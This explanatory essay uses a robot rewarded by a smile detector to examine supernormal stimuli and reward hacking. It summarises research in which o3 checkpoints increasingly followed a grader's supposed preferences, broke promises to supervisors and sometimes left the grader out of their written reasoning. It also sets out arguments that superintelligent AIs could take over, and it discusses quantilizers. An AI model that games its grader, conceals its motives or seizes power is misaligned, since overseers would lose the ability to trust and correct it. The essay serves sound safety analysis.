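Accuracy on ordinary images does give some protection to a robot with few choices. Suppose that a fraction $q$ of the images it might come across are fakes that score higher than any real smile. If it looks at $N$ of them at random and goes to the highest-scoring one, the chance that it ends up with a fake is

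$$1 - (1-q)^N$$

With one such fake in 10,000 images, a robot that looks at 100 images has about a 1% chance of choosing a fake. The chance is 63% if it looks at 10,000 images and over 99% if it looks at 50,000. The detector is equally accurate in all three cases, but a robot that looks at more images is more likely to find one of the detector's rare mistakes, and it chooses any that it finds.

A robot that designs its own posters isn't drawing from ordinary images, so the one-in-10,000 figure doesn't apply. Adversarial training can extend the protection to small changes around ordinary images, but a test of it shows only that known attacks failed, and a stronger one might succeed. To find out whether real people score highest, the makers would have to search for high-scoring fakes themselves, at least as hard as the robot could, and compare the results with a large collection of real smiles.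 Finding no fake that scored higher would be much stronger evidence than near-perfect accuracy on test photographs, though the search could still have missed one.

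## Would the agent want what its detector scores highest?

Suppose the household robot's makers run that search and find a poster that outscores every real smile. The robot might still ignore the poster, because the camera model only supplies its reward, and what the robot pursues depends on what it learned from that reward.

In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes distinguishes reward from desire, which people often confuse. A reward is a signal inside the learner. Eating cheese will probably trigger reward signals in a hungry mouse, but the cheese itself isn't a reward. A desire is a learned concept that was active just before a reward and now seems good as an end in itself. Byrnes is describing brains, but the distinction also applies to the robot, whose reward is the camera score. The robot could come to want its family's company, the poster, or a high camera score, but it would have to learn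 any of these desires.

### Three robots and a poster

Suppose each visit to a real person brings a reward of 1 and each visit to a fake brings 4. Three robots have learned to value people at 1, and none has met a fake.

The frozen robot no longer learns, so if it gives unfamiliar things a value of 0, it will keep choosing people, however high the poster scores.

The learning robot also starts with a value of 0 for fakes, but it keeps updating. After each visit, it moves its estimate $V$ a tenth of the way toward the reward $r$ that it received:

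$$V \leftarrow V + 0.1\,(r - V)$$

The agent normally goes to whichever option it values more, but at each choice it has a one in a hundred chance of trying a fake anyway.

| Visits to fakes | Value of a fake | Choices made, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 200 |
| 3 | 1.08 | 300 |
| 10 | 2.61 | about 307 |

After three visits the robot prefers fakes, but by chance about 42% of robots like this would still prefer people after 300 choices. Once the robot prefers fakes, it chooses one nearly every time, so the next seven visits take only about seven choices. A weaker fake, with a reward of 1.1, would need 23 visits before the robot preferred it, or about 2,300 choices. Makers who watched the robot for the first thousand would almost certainly see it preferring people.

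The predicting robot estimates the score its camera model would output for each option and picks the option with the highest estimate. It goes to a poster the first time it sees one. It might also look for posters, or print one, without ever having received a reward from a fake. A robot that wrongly expected posters to score 0.8 would stay with the family.

The frozen robot is safe only if it values fakes at 0, as we assumed. In the earlier example of a straight-line detector, a smile at position 0.5 scores 1 and a poster at 3.5 scores 4. If the robot noticed during training that wider smiles bring more reward, it may have learned the whole line. It would then value the poster at 4 without having visited it, and freezing the robot would preserve that mistake. Many of Hanson's pigeons did something similar when they pecked most at a green that had never brought them food.

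### What reward leaves behind

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that a trained agent does not aim at reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) draws on his argument in noting that a model can reliably earn high reward without reasoning about reward or having any concept of it. The paper also cites a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right, which had worked just as well in training.

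*Models Don't Get Reward* discusses a related view, in which reward selects among possible models. A model can do well under that selection if its internal goal merely correlates with reward. On either view, the frozen and learning robots are fairly ordinary, and the predicting robot is a special case that training may or may not produce.

That is only partly reassuring, because an agent that doesn't aim at reward still aims at something, and that thing may have exaggerated versions. For example, the agent that ran to the right might keep running down a very long corridor, even though a better coin would not affect it.

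In Byrnes's account, when learning continues, a learned desire persists only if it captures a real and lasting pattern in the reward. Otherwise the learner soon unlearns it. For example, genes can build a reward function that penalises the sight of a big spider, but not one that directly detects a spider nearby and out of view. An animal might at first fear both the visible spider and the hidden one, because the two situations are so similar. But if only the visible spider brings a penalty, the fear of the hidden one will fade, and closing its eyes will be enough to make the animal feel better. Byrnes thinks brains avoid this because the reward signal itself generalises from seeing a thing to thinking about it.

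The household robot has no such mechanism. It might at first value family members even when they are in the next room, because they are the people who smile at its camera. If the camera is its only source of reward, that value would fade too. A robot that never stops learning should come to want what its detector rewards, so it would want the fake after meeting it a few times.

The same learning process can also reverse the preference for fakes. If the makers corrected the camera model so that fakes brought a reward of 0, a robot that valued them at 4 and was still learning would return to people after 14 more visits. If the makers had already stopped its updates, it would stay with the posters.

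### The ice cream dispute

Nate Soares uses human taste to argue that AIs won't reliably want what their makers train them to want. In the Clearer Thinking podcast interview *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), he says that a liking for sweet and fatty food led our ancestors to eat healthily. Anyone watching them would have seen little wrong with their diet, except perhaps when they found a honeycomb. Once people had better technology, the same liking led them to invent Oreos and Doritos.

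Yudkowsky makes the same argument with ice cream. One critic replied that reinforcement learning is working as it should in this example. Someone eats ice cream, their reward circuits fire, and they become more likely to eat it again. If eating it weren't rewarding, they would never acquire the taste.

The critic counts a person's lifetime as the training, and evolution as the process that produced the reward function. On this view, modern people are new copies of the system, trained on different data than their ancestors were, rather than a trained system that has run into unfamiliar inputs. The lesson for AI would simply be to avoid rewarding bad actions. Designers are better placed to do that than evolution was, because they choose the training data and can change the rewards when they spot a problem. The critic accepts that this isn't easy, since many modern reward functions are learned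 and nobody knows their exact shape.

Yudkowsky's defenders thought this amounted to telling people to use the correct reward function. Sooner or later, they said, an agent leaves its curated training data and encounters things its makers didn't choose. At that point, the makers have fixed how the agent's reward is computed but don't control which experiences produce it, and evolution was in the same position.

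The two sides disagree less about ice cream than they seem to. Like the learning robot, a person who acquires the taste has a fixed detector, meets a new object that scores highly on it, and comes to prefer that object after the first few encounters. The critic is right that the preference depends on a rewarded encounter. But to avoid rewarding the household robot for fakes, its designers would need either a camera model that never scores a fake above a person or a way to keep the robot away from every fake that does score higher. Nobody can yet guarantee such a model, and keeping the robot away from those fakes is difficult in a house full of pictures.

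The advice also doesn't help with the predicting robot, which doesn't need a first taste. People sometimes behave like that robot, as when a picture on a menu leads them to order a dessert they have never tried.

Another participant in the dispute suggested an AI that foresees which experiences would damage its values and avoids them, as many people avoid addictive drugs. Such a robot might correctly predict that a poster would score 4 and keep away for that reason. It would then be able to predict its detector's scores without wanting what scores highest. The sceptical reply was that someone still has to work out which values are worth keeping and which experiences would erode them, which would mean solving the original problem.

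### Simulated people and engineered temptations

*Machine Love* (Lehman, 2023) simulates what happens when the most tempting option is also a poor one. Its agents represent people using apps and social media. Each agent wanders around a grid and has five needs, based on Abraham Maslow's hierarchy. From lowest to highest, they are survival, safety, belonging, esteem and self-actualisation. The agent works on the lowest need it hasn't met.

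Some squares on the grid satisfy a need. Each of these has a salience, which is how strongly it attracts the agent, and a replenishment rate, which is how quickly it satisfies the need. The agent remembers the squares it has found and returns to the most salient one for its current need.

In the supportive version of the grid, the more salient squares also satisfied needs faster. In the adversarial version, Lehman added squares for belonging that were more salient than the ordinary ones but satisfied that need more slowly. The agents preferred the added squares. They spent more time trying to satisfy their needs and had fewer of them met on average. The slower the added squares were, the worse the agents did. The differences were statistically significant over 40 runs.

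An example with made-up numbers shows why. Suppose an ordinary square satisfies the need for belonging in 20 steps, and an added one works at a quarter of the speed, so it takes 80. If the agent gets hungry after 50 steps, it has to leave the added square before that need is satisfied. It eats, returns to the same square and gets hungry again too soon, so it hardly ever moves on to the need for esteem.

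Lehman then let an optimisation program adjust the salience, speed and number of the belonging squares. When the program's goal was to keep agents engaged, engagement and met needs rose together at first. Then the program settled on many highly salient squares that did little for the agents, and the number of needs met fell. When the goal was to meet the agents' needs, the program made the squares both highly salient and fast. So making the squares attractive harmed the agents only when the squares did little to meet their needs.

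Lehman built the preference for the tempting squares into the agents' fixed rules, so they didn't learn it. The simulation shows how such a preference hurts the agents and how an optimiser can exploit it, but not that training would produce it. An agent that tracked how quickly each square satisfied it, as the learning robot tracks rewards, would probably abandon the added squares after a few visits.

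The household robot is less likely to correct itself than Lehman's agents are. After visiting a tempting square, those agents still lack belonging, which a learner could notice. The robot gets its full reward from the poster every time, and the harm falls on the family.

### Do trained models pursue reward?

It is hard to tell from ordinary behaviour whether an AI wants reward or wants what its makers hoped to reward, because both usually lead to the same actions. Soares makes a similar point about evolution: ancestral humans would have had plenty of children whether they cared about passing on their genes or only about things that went along with it. Birth control eventually made it possible to tell these motives apart.

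Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research found a way to separate them in language models. They studied checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 (copies saved at different points during training) from a reinforcement learning run that aimed to make the model more capable and included no safety training. An automated grader scored the model's outputs, and those scores determined the reward.

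The team made two copies of a checkpoint and trained each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who preferred honesty. The other set swapped the two preferences. The team then gave both copies a task they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
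|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. In both versions, the grader rewarded the opposite of what the leadership wanted. The late checkpoint usually did what the grader rewarded, even when that meant being honest against the leadership's wishes, and it often stated this choice in its written reasoning.

Telling the model about the grader in the prompt would have been simpler, but the model might not have believed it or might have recognised a test. The team saw a newer model, GPT-5.5, treat the conflict between grader and user as a test and side with the user.

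They also ran 14 coding evaluations in which the documents described trivial preferences, such as which kind of quotation mark to use. On average, later checkpoints followed the grader over users or developers more often, although the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, the results changed comparatively little during training. This makes it less likely that later checkpoints were just more easily influenced by documents.

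The team tested a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to exploit flaws in its tests. Changing what this model believed about the grader shifted its behaviour by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

These results are the best evidence so far on whether the predicting robot is realistic. The models had only read about the grader's supposed preferences and were never rewarded for following them, but they still acted on them. A household robot built on such a model might read in a manual that its camera model scores posters highest, then go to the nearest poster.

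That comparison is imperfect because breaking a promise to finish a task is much closer to what the models did in training than abandoning a family for a poster would be. The method also can't show whether a model seeks the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to itself. Højmark and colleagues add that the tendency can depend on the setting. A model may reason about graders during coding tasks that resemble its training but rely on simpler habits in conversation.

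Models' written reasoning doesn't always show when they are doing this, either. In tests designed to bring out this behavior, graders were mentioned in 30–32% of the o3 checkpoints' written reasoning, but the checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42% of cases. Reading the robot's reasoning might therefore miss some occasions when it was pursuing its score.

### A favourite thing of its own

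In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares expect powerful AIs to want something stranger than a high score. As the writer Zvi Mowshowitz summarizes their argument in *Book Review* (2025), training an AI to achieve some result gives it a bundle of drives that together produce that result during training. If circumstances change and a drive no longer contributes to the result, the AI still keeps it. They call the preferences of a mature AI "practically impossible to predict".

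If they are right, the image the detector scores highest is a poor guide to what the agent wants most. Suppose the lamps in the house were usually on when the family was home and smiling. The robot might have learned to want warm light on pale surfaces. It could then want a lampshade most, even though the detector would score one near 0.

Soares concedes in the Clearer Thinking interview that an AI might care a little about something like people, but he doesn't think this would help, because "happy, healthy, flourishing people" are almost never the best answer to a problem an AI could be trying to solve. He says people cared somewhat about wolves and bred them into dogs, which suited their other preferences better. He imagines an AI that builds farms of "puppets that are vaguely human-shaped". The book's online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 5*, also argues that humans are rarely the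 most efficient solution to anything. Mowshowitz compares the AI's preference to an itch that people happen to scratch, and says the AI could design something that scratches it better.

The book's examples include an imaginary chatbot called Mink. Scene Wiki's *mink* quotes a review of the book in which Mink lies about its aims "even if it really wants perfect optimized partners". Such a partner would be an exaggerated fake by the standard of the AI's own drives, however the original detector would score it.

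The breeding of wolves into dogs is a reasonable example of how caring about something can lead to replacing it. But breeders needed control over the animals for many generations, and people who prefer dogs have also protected wild wolves. The example shows that someone with both a preference and the means to act on it can create a substitute. It is less informative about how different an AI's preferred substitute would be from real people.

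The book relies heavily on evolution for that. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, objects that no engineer could pause evolution, check how it was going and add a test. AI companies can do all three, and they also have to sell useful products and obey the law. Soares would reply that tests on a weak AI can't show what it will want once it can create options of its own. The objection seems stronger for the household robot than for a superintelligence, because the robot's makers can put it in a room with a poster and see what it does.

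### Does it matter what an AI likes most?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, rebuilt the book's argument in a talk in December 2025. It comes to roughly this:

1. AIs built with anything like current techniques will have a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn high reward in training.
2. What they most want will be a world that is basically worthless by human standards.
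3. Superintelligent AIs will be able to take over and get what they most want.
4. If people build such AIs, the AIs will therefore create that worthless world.

Carlsmith has doubts about the first premise. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so they couldn't come to want it. Models that learn from human writing do have concepts such as goodness, and training could attach their motives to these. A robot built on such a model might come to want its family's company because it already has a concept of a family and doesn't have to learn one from smiles. Carlsmith also points out that developers have found it fairly easy to produce reasonable assistants, and that people who count each alarming failure as evidence should count the successes too.

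He still finds the premise plausible. One of his examples is a transcript in which an OpenAI model considers whether to cheat and keeps repeating the phrase "they parted illusions".

Carlsmith objects mainly to the conclusion drawn from this, which assumes that our future depends on which world an AI would like best. That makes sense only if the AI will have unlimited power to create that world, and he wouldn't trust a human with such power either. He would rather build AIs that follow instructions safely, and perhaps refuse appalling orders without resisting correction. Yudkowsky has argued that a small flaw in an AI's values could ruin everything, but Carlsmith knows of no comparable argument that a small flaw would ruin this more modest kind of safety. He accepts that it could still be hard to achieve, because an AI that pursues long-term goals resourcefully has reasons to stop people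 from interfering.

On his account, an AI with strange motives will behave oddly on some unfamiliar inputs. Further argument is needed to show that these are the inputs that matter, or that the odd behaviour would be catastrophic. He compares this with image classifiers, which can mistake a gorilla for a school bus if someone alters the picture in the right way.

The comparison is less reassuring for the predicting robot, which would seek out the altered picture. Carlsmith's more modest kind of safety could still limit the harm. If the robot reliably leaves the poster when someone asks for help, the family may not much mind that it would rather have stayed. The makers would then have a safe robot, but not the one they set out to build, which would value people most.

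## Why do people still mostly prefer real people?

Humans come closer than any robot to valuing people above everything else. They respond to faces, voices and smiles, and dolls, films and chatbots provide all three, yet most people still seem to care far more about their families and friends. Either the detectors humans use to recognize these features are harder to fool than a gull chick's, or something else keeps people attached to one another.

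### Babies with bigger eyes

Fakes do work on people to some extent. In 1943 the ethologist Konrad Lorenz proposed that certain features, which he called the baby schema, make people want to look after whatever has them. Kawaguchi and Waller (2024), in *Lorenz's classic 'baby schema'*, translate his original list: a large head, a domed forehead, large eyes set low in the face, short thick limbs, a rounded body, soft skin and chubby cheeks. Lorenz's drawing puts a child, jerboa, Pekinese and robin beside a man, hare, hound and golden oriole. The appealing animals are adults, so his claim covered anything with these features, not only the young.

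Glocker, Langleben and colleagues, in *Baby Schema in Infant Faces Induces Cuteness Perception*, tested this with photographs of 17 real babies. They edited each photograph to give the baby a rounder face, a higher forehead, bigger eyes and a smaller nose and mouth, and made another version with the opposite changes. One group of 62 students rated how cute each baby was, and another 44 rated how much they would like to take care of it. Both men and women found the enhanced babies cuter than the unaltered ones. The women also wanted to take care of the enhanced babies more, but the men's caretaking ratings showed no significant difference.

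The team kept every feature within two standard deviations of the average for real babies, so no single feature was extreme. But the enhanced faces were babyish in every feature measured, while real babies usually have a mix of more and less babyish features. On a score that averaged all six measurements, the unaltered faces had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and the enhanced faces scored 1.0. Very few real babies would score that high, so the enhanced faces count as mild supernormal stimuli even though they look like ordinary portraits.

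In *Baby schema modulates the brain reward system in nulliparous women* (2009), Glocker, Langleben and colleagues scanned 16 childless women as they looked at the same faces. Enhanced babies produced more activity than unaltered ones in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in anticipating rewards. However, Kawaguchi and Waller cite two studies of mothers by another group that found no difference in the brain's response. It is also unclear how much of the response is innate. Children aged 3 to 6 years already look longer at more babyish faces, but babies aged 3 to 6 months look longer at adults than at other babies.

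The response even extends to machines. In *Isn't It Cute*, Miesler, Leder and Herrmann (2011) altered pictures of car fronts to make them more babyish, for example by enlarging the headlights. The 57 participants rated the altered cars cuter than the originals, and their facial muscles also showed a more positive response.

None of this shows that anyone would neglect a real baby for a cuter fake. Participants rated pictures one at a time, so they could like all of them. Evidence on real parents suggests cuteness has a more limited effect. Kawaguchi and Waller describe a study in which mothers of more attractive babies were more affectionate and playful, while mothers of less attractive ones tended to stick to routine care. If the babies' looks caused this difference, the less attractive ones were at a real disadvantage, but their mothers still looked after them.

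### Faces of people who don't exist

AI-generated faces can seem more human than real ones. In *AI Hyperrealism*, Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023) showed 124 White Americans a mixture of photographs of White people and White faces made by the image generator StyleGAN2, and asked which were human. Participants judged 65.9% of the generated faces to be human, but only 51.1% of the real ones. Those who made the most mistakes about generated faces also tended to be the most confident.

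The team found the same effect, though only for White faces, when they reanalysed an experiment Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid published in 2022. StyleGAN2 was trained mostly on White faces, and Miller and colleagues suggest that its White faces are therefore especially average. People find average faces familiar and have trouble telling them apart. If Miller and colleagues are right, these faces seem real because they are typical, like the machine-written text that search models favour, and not because any feature is exaggerated.

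Nightingale and Farid also had 223 people rate faces for trustworthiness, and the generated ones scored 7.7% higher. Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico (2026) cite this result in *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* and report a new experiment with 54 people. They found generated faces more attractive than real ones (4.58 compared with 3.55 on a seven-point scale), but didn't mistake them for real people more often. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) tested 172 young adults on faces from Adobe Firefly, a newer type of generator, and also found no hyperrealism.

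| Source of the generated faces | Generated faces judged human | Real faces judged human |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2, White faces (2022) | 69.5% | 52.2% |
| StyleGAN2, other faces (2022) | 50.5% | 51.3% |
| StyleGAN2, White faces (2023) | 65.9% | 51.1% |
| Generated Photos, White faces (2026) | 35% | 65% |
| Adobe Firefly, mixed faces (2026) | 43% | 74% |

People may have got better at spotting AI images, but the newer experiments also differ in other ways. Ivory and colleagues, for instance, first showed participants labelled examples of both kinds of face. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, report the highest accuracy. Their 1,664 participants averaged 85.2% when judging real portraits and ones made with ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 in July 2025. But two thirds of the images were AI-generated, so if each person's trials had the same proportions, someone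 who answered "AI" every time would have scored about 67%.

Other results are less encouraging. Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025) found that AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs. Ivory's participants classified only 54% of voices correctly, although *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* suggests that cloned voices don't yet sound more real than real ones.

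The fakes have their clearest lead in attractiveness. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026), 550 people rated 1,374 generated and photographed faces from 1 to 7. The photographs averaged 3.10, and faces from each of the 23 generators averaged 0.34 to 2.06 points higher, although the prompts never mentioned looks. The researchers also used automated measures to compare a larger set of generated faces with photographs of professional fashion models. The fashion models scored higher on average, but 23% of the generated faces outscored the median fashion model.

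Fakes can also harm real people without replacing them. In a second experiment, 570 participants assessed job applicants. Those who had seen candidates with especially attractive AI-generated faces rated a later set of real candidates as less hireable and less trustworthy. Retouched photographs had no such effect. Kawaguchi and Waller cite an experiment with a similar result for babies, in which people who had just looked at cute babies or puppies found the next baby less cute.

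Most of these experiments asked people to judge pictures of strangers, which is very different from asking whose company they would prefer. They also provide little evidence about how people respond once they know that a face is fake. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites an experiment in which people saw real photographs described as either authentic or AI-generated. The description affected how people perceived some of the faces, though not angry ones. So people's response to a face can depend on whether they believe it is real, as well as on how it looks.

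### How an absent friend can be rewarding

Belief plays a large part in Steven Byrnes's account of human social drives, which could explain why people stay attached to friends they can't see. His *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) divides the brain into a part that learns and a part whose circuits are mostly innate. The innate part, in the brainstem and hypothalamus, contains the detectors that recognise other members of the same species. These detectors are crude. Byrnes thinks the visual ones respond to fairly simple patterns of blobs and movement, so a doll could easily set them off.

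When any of these detectors responds, it switches on a signal that Byrnes calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag. A second circuit, the short-term predictor, learns which thoughts tend to accompany the flag. If you often see your friend Zoe, the predictor learns to associate thoughts of her with the flag. Its prediction can then switch on the flag without a detector responding, so thinking about Zoe is enough even when she is in another country.

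But whenever you think about Zoe and no face appears, the predictor's error should weaken the link. If each thought weakened it by a tenth, only 12% would remain after 20 thoughts. This is how the household robot would lose interest in family members in the next room. Byrnes suggests that the brain avoids this problem by controlling when its predictors learn. In his example, a predictor updates while a person is paying attention to what is in front of them, but not while they are remembering or imagining. Thinking about Zoe would then not weaken the link.

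The flag alone doesn't make people care about anyone. Byrnes proposes that it also makes the brain briefly stop attending to its own body. If a feeling such as distress comes to mind at that moment, the brain treats it as the other person's. A friend's apparent pleasure is then rewarding and their distress unpleasant, while the reverse is true for an enemy. The effect is stronger for people who seem important.

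In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes calls the friendly version "Sympathy Reward" and points out that it depends on what we believe about a friend, even one who is far away. Other social rewards can work this way too. If someone you admire made a confusing remark an hour ago and you only now realise it was a compliment, the pleasure comes from the thought alone, since nothing around you has changed.

If this is right, a person wants something from a smile that the household robot doesn't, which is to enjoy someone else's happiness. The robot gets its reward whenever a smile appears on camera, even if the smile is on a poster. A person's face detector may respond to the poster just as readily, but the person also knows that paper has no feelings. A smiling friend offers real happiness to enjoy, and a bigger smile on a poster can't easily make up for its absence.

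Byrnes is very confident about the innate detectors and the predictors, fairly confident about the mechanism for reading other people's feelings, and much less confident about the specific circuit for compassion. Nobody has located the flag in the brain. He suggests looking for it by finding a detector, such as the one for faces, and tracing where its signals go. Until someone finds it, his account is a detailed hypothesis that fits everyday experience, and other mechanisms might explain that experience equally well.

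### Sympathy in the wrong place

A system that responds to beliefs can make mistakes when those beliefs are wrong. Byrnes's examples include concern for the welfare of teddy bears and the real case of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who tried to help the company's language model, LaMDA, because he thought it was sentient. LaMDA had no face and communicated in text, so an innate detector for faces or voices would have had nothing to respond to, but a learned predictor could have responded to the conversation.

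People can also fail to sympathise with a real person. They may overlook the person, notice a deformity instead of the face, see the person as an enemy or as unimportant, or wrongly assume the person is fine. Byrnes adds that these mistakes can be tempting because thinking about a friend's suffering is unpleasant and looking away brings relief.

The opposite temptation is to imagine happy feelings where there are none. Byrnes considers this a minor effect, and with teddy bears it probably is. But it could matter more with a chatbot that always seems delighted to hear from its user.

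His theory also suggests why such a chatbot might be hard to give up. He argues that the compassion circuit is most active when the other person is thinking about you, for example when they make eye contact or call your name. People therefore come to want others to feel good about them in particular, which we experience as wanting to be liked. Unlike a friend, whose attention wanders, a chatbot always responds to what the user has just said.

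### Do many cues protect us?

Human attachment may also be strong because it rests on many cues at once. Some birds won't feed a healthy chick if a single cue is missing, while others will feed a cuckoo that supplies the right cues. But human parents still love a child who has lost her voice or has a bandaged face.

The argument is that a mother gets rewards from many sources, including how her child looks, sounds and smells, and perhaps less direct signs such as the child telling her that everything is fine. The simplest thing she can learn that fits all of these rewards is to care about the child, and once she does, no single cue matters much.

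This works well for missing cues, but an exaggerated fake has too much of a cue. Whether having many cues protects against that depends on how they combine. Suppose there are four cues, and a healthy child scores 1 on each, while a doll scores 5 on one and 0 on the others.

| Way of combining the cues | Child | Child with one cue missing | Doll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add them up | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Add them up, but count each as 1 at most | 4 | 3 | 1 |
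| Multiply them | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the cues add up, the mother still loves the child with a missing cue, but she loves the doll more. If the cues multiply, she ignores the doll but also rejects the child. Only multiplying the cues gives the result we see in human parents. Under that rule, even a doll that exaggerated all four cues could at most tie with the child.

Nobody has shown that human parents follow this rule. Reed warblers don't seem to, since a cuckoo chick's rapid calls make up for its having only one mouth instead of a brood's several. For people, Kawaguchi and Waller note that eye size alone is a poor guide to how cute a baby looks, and that the overall arrangement of the face matters too. That makes it unlikely that parents simply add up the features of a face, but it doesn't show how they combine a child's face with her voice, her smell and everything they know about her.

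Several cues can also make a fake easier to catch. Ivory's participants accepted 43% of the generated faces and 49% of the cloned voices as real. If those mistakes were independent, they would accept a fake person with both a face and a voice only about 21% of the time. People who were good at spotting fake faces were barely better than others at spotting fake voices, which partly supports this assumption. But the experiment never paired a face with a voice. A company could also design the two to match, and one convincing cue might then make people less suspicious of the other.

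Parents also love a particular child, which may matter as much as the number of cues. They can admit that the neighbours' baby is cuter without wanting to swap. The household robot's camera model has no such attachment, because it gives the same smile the same score whoever is smiling.

### Could AI companions replace friends?

AI companions, chatbots that people use as friends or partners, are a more direct test of human attachment than pictures are. One way to find out whether they replace human friends is to ask people about both. Suppose a survey of young people found that 30% had used an AI companion and 90% had at least one strong in-person friendship.

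If 30% of the sample had used an AI companion and 10% had no strong in-person friendship, at least two thirds of companion users would have such a friendship, even if everyone without one had used a companion. For most users, the AI wouldn't have replaced human friendship altogether.

Such a result would be evidence against the idea that anyone who tries an artificial friend will abandon real ones. It would be weaker evidence about whether people prefer real friends, because someone who tried an artificial one once would count as a user, and someone who had gone from five close friends to one would still count as having a strong friendship. The figures also wouldn't show which friend a person would give up if they had to choose, or how they divide their time.

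A survey might also find that companion users were lonelier than everyone else, but that wouldn't show why. AI companions might make people lonely by taking up time they would have spent with others, or lonely people might be more likely to look for a companion. Suppose 300 people in a group of 1,000 are lonely, and 40% of them try an AI companion, compared with 30% of the rest. About 36% of the users will then be lonely, compared with 27% of everyone else, even if the companions have no effect on loneliness.

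A third factor, such as moving to a new town, could also lead to both loneliness and AI use. Companions could relieve loneliness somewhat even if their users are lonelier than other people, much as people who take painkillers are in more pain than people who don't. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need to randomly choose some people to receive a companion and follow everyone's friendships for long enough to see a change.

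Mishra, in *Irresistible by Design*, expects AI companions to do serious harm. He calls them supernormal stimuli because they offer endless patience and perfect attention without the friction of a real relationship. He also argues that they are more dangerous than older examples, such as junk food, because they can learn what keeps each user coming back and adapt to it.

Mishra supports this with criticism of one company, Character.AI, and with accounts of its users. He accepts that people vary in susceptibility and that some will benefit. The comparison with supernormal stimuli is reasonable, but the term requires users to respond more strongly to an AI companion than to a good friend, and he gives no evidence that they do. The companion might instead be like the poster that is always smiling, and users may spend time with it mainly because it is available at three in the morning.

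Even if research showed that people who use AI companions keep their human friends, pessimists could reply that people haven't yet faced fakes fully optimised against them. The enhanced babies were made by changing six measurements in a photograph, most of the generated faces came from systems that weren't asked to make them beautiful, and AI companions are new. If a company spent years adjusting a companion's face, voice and personality to one person's reactions, the behaviour of today's users might tell us little about how that person would respond.

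The reply is plausible, but it assumes that more optimisation would still help a lot. That may be true for faces, since image generators already produce more attractive faces than those in ordinary photographs. It is less clear for friendship. Many people know that their companion is a program, and if Byrnes is right, this knowledge should limit how much sympathy they feel for it. A prettier face wouldn't remove that limit, but convincing users that the companion has feelings might. LaMDA, using only text, convinced an engineer at the company that built it.

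## Can a reward be designed so that real people score best?

An agent prefers an exaggerated fake only if its reward depends on the features it detects, the features that score highest aren't those of real people, it can reach a high-scoring fake, and it chooses based on the score. A designer can solve the problem by removing any one of these conditions. A household robot has to move and pick things up to be useful, so most proposals target a condition other than reach.

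### Choosing from the best few

One approach keeps the detector as it is but has the robot search less hard for the highest score. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed such an agent, the quantilizer, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises it. A quantilizer starts with a range of ordinary options, such as actions a person might take, weighted by how likely a person is to take them. It ranks these by expected score and picks at random from the best fraction, $q$.

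Suppose the robot has 10,000 equally ordinary ways to spend the next hour, and one of them is to sit in front of an exaggerated poster that outscores everything else. A maximiser, which always takes the highest score, chooses the poster every time. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ picks at random from the best 100 options, so it chooses the poster 1% of the time. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the general rule:

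$$Q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}$$

$D(a)$ is how often option $a$ comes up in ordinary behaviour, and $Q(a)$ is how often the quantilizer chooses it. The fake's score doesn't appear in the rule, so once a poster is among the best 100 options, a wider grin makes the robot no more likely to choose it.

The table shows the effect of different values of $q$ in this example, assuming the ordinary options' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

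| Fraction $q$ | Options it picks from | Chance of choosing the fake | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1% | 0.995 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 10% | 0.9995 |
| Maximiser | 1 | 100% | 1 |

Lowering $q$ from 0.1 to 0.01 adds only 0.045 to the average score and makes the fake ten times as likely. Makers who watched only the scores would keep lowering it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) objects that lowering $q$ seems to improve performance while the risk grows until the system fails, possibly without warning.

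The protection also depends heavily on which options count as ordinary. If posters make up one in 100 of them instead of one in 10,000, the rule for $q = 0.01$ allows the robot to choose a poster every time. A robot that prints posters could bring this about by itself if its makers define "ordinary" by what is in the house. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) describes the main problem with quantilizers as finding a range of options in which a random choice from the best 1% will probably do the job, but a random choice from the whole range is still safe. Such a range may be hard to find for curing a disease, since hardly anything people ordinarily do would work. It seems easier to find for keeping a family company, because guests do that all the time and very few of them choose a poster over the family.

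Small risks also add up. A robot with a 1% chance of choosing the fake each hour has a 63% chance of choosing it at least once in 100 hours. An hour with a poster does little harm, but if the robot can do something irreversible, one bad choice could cause lasting harm. Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

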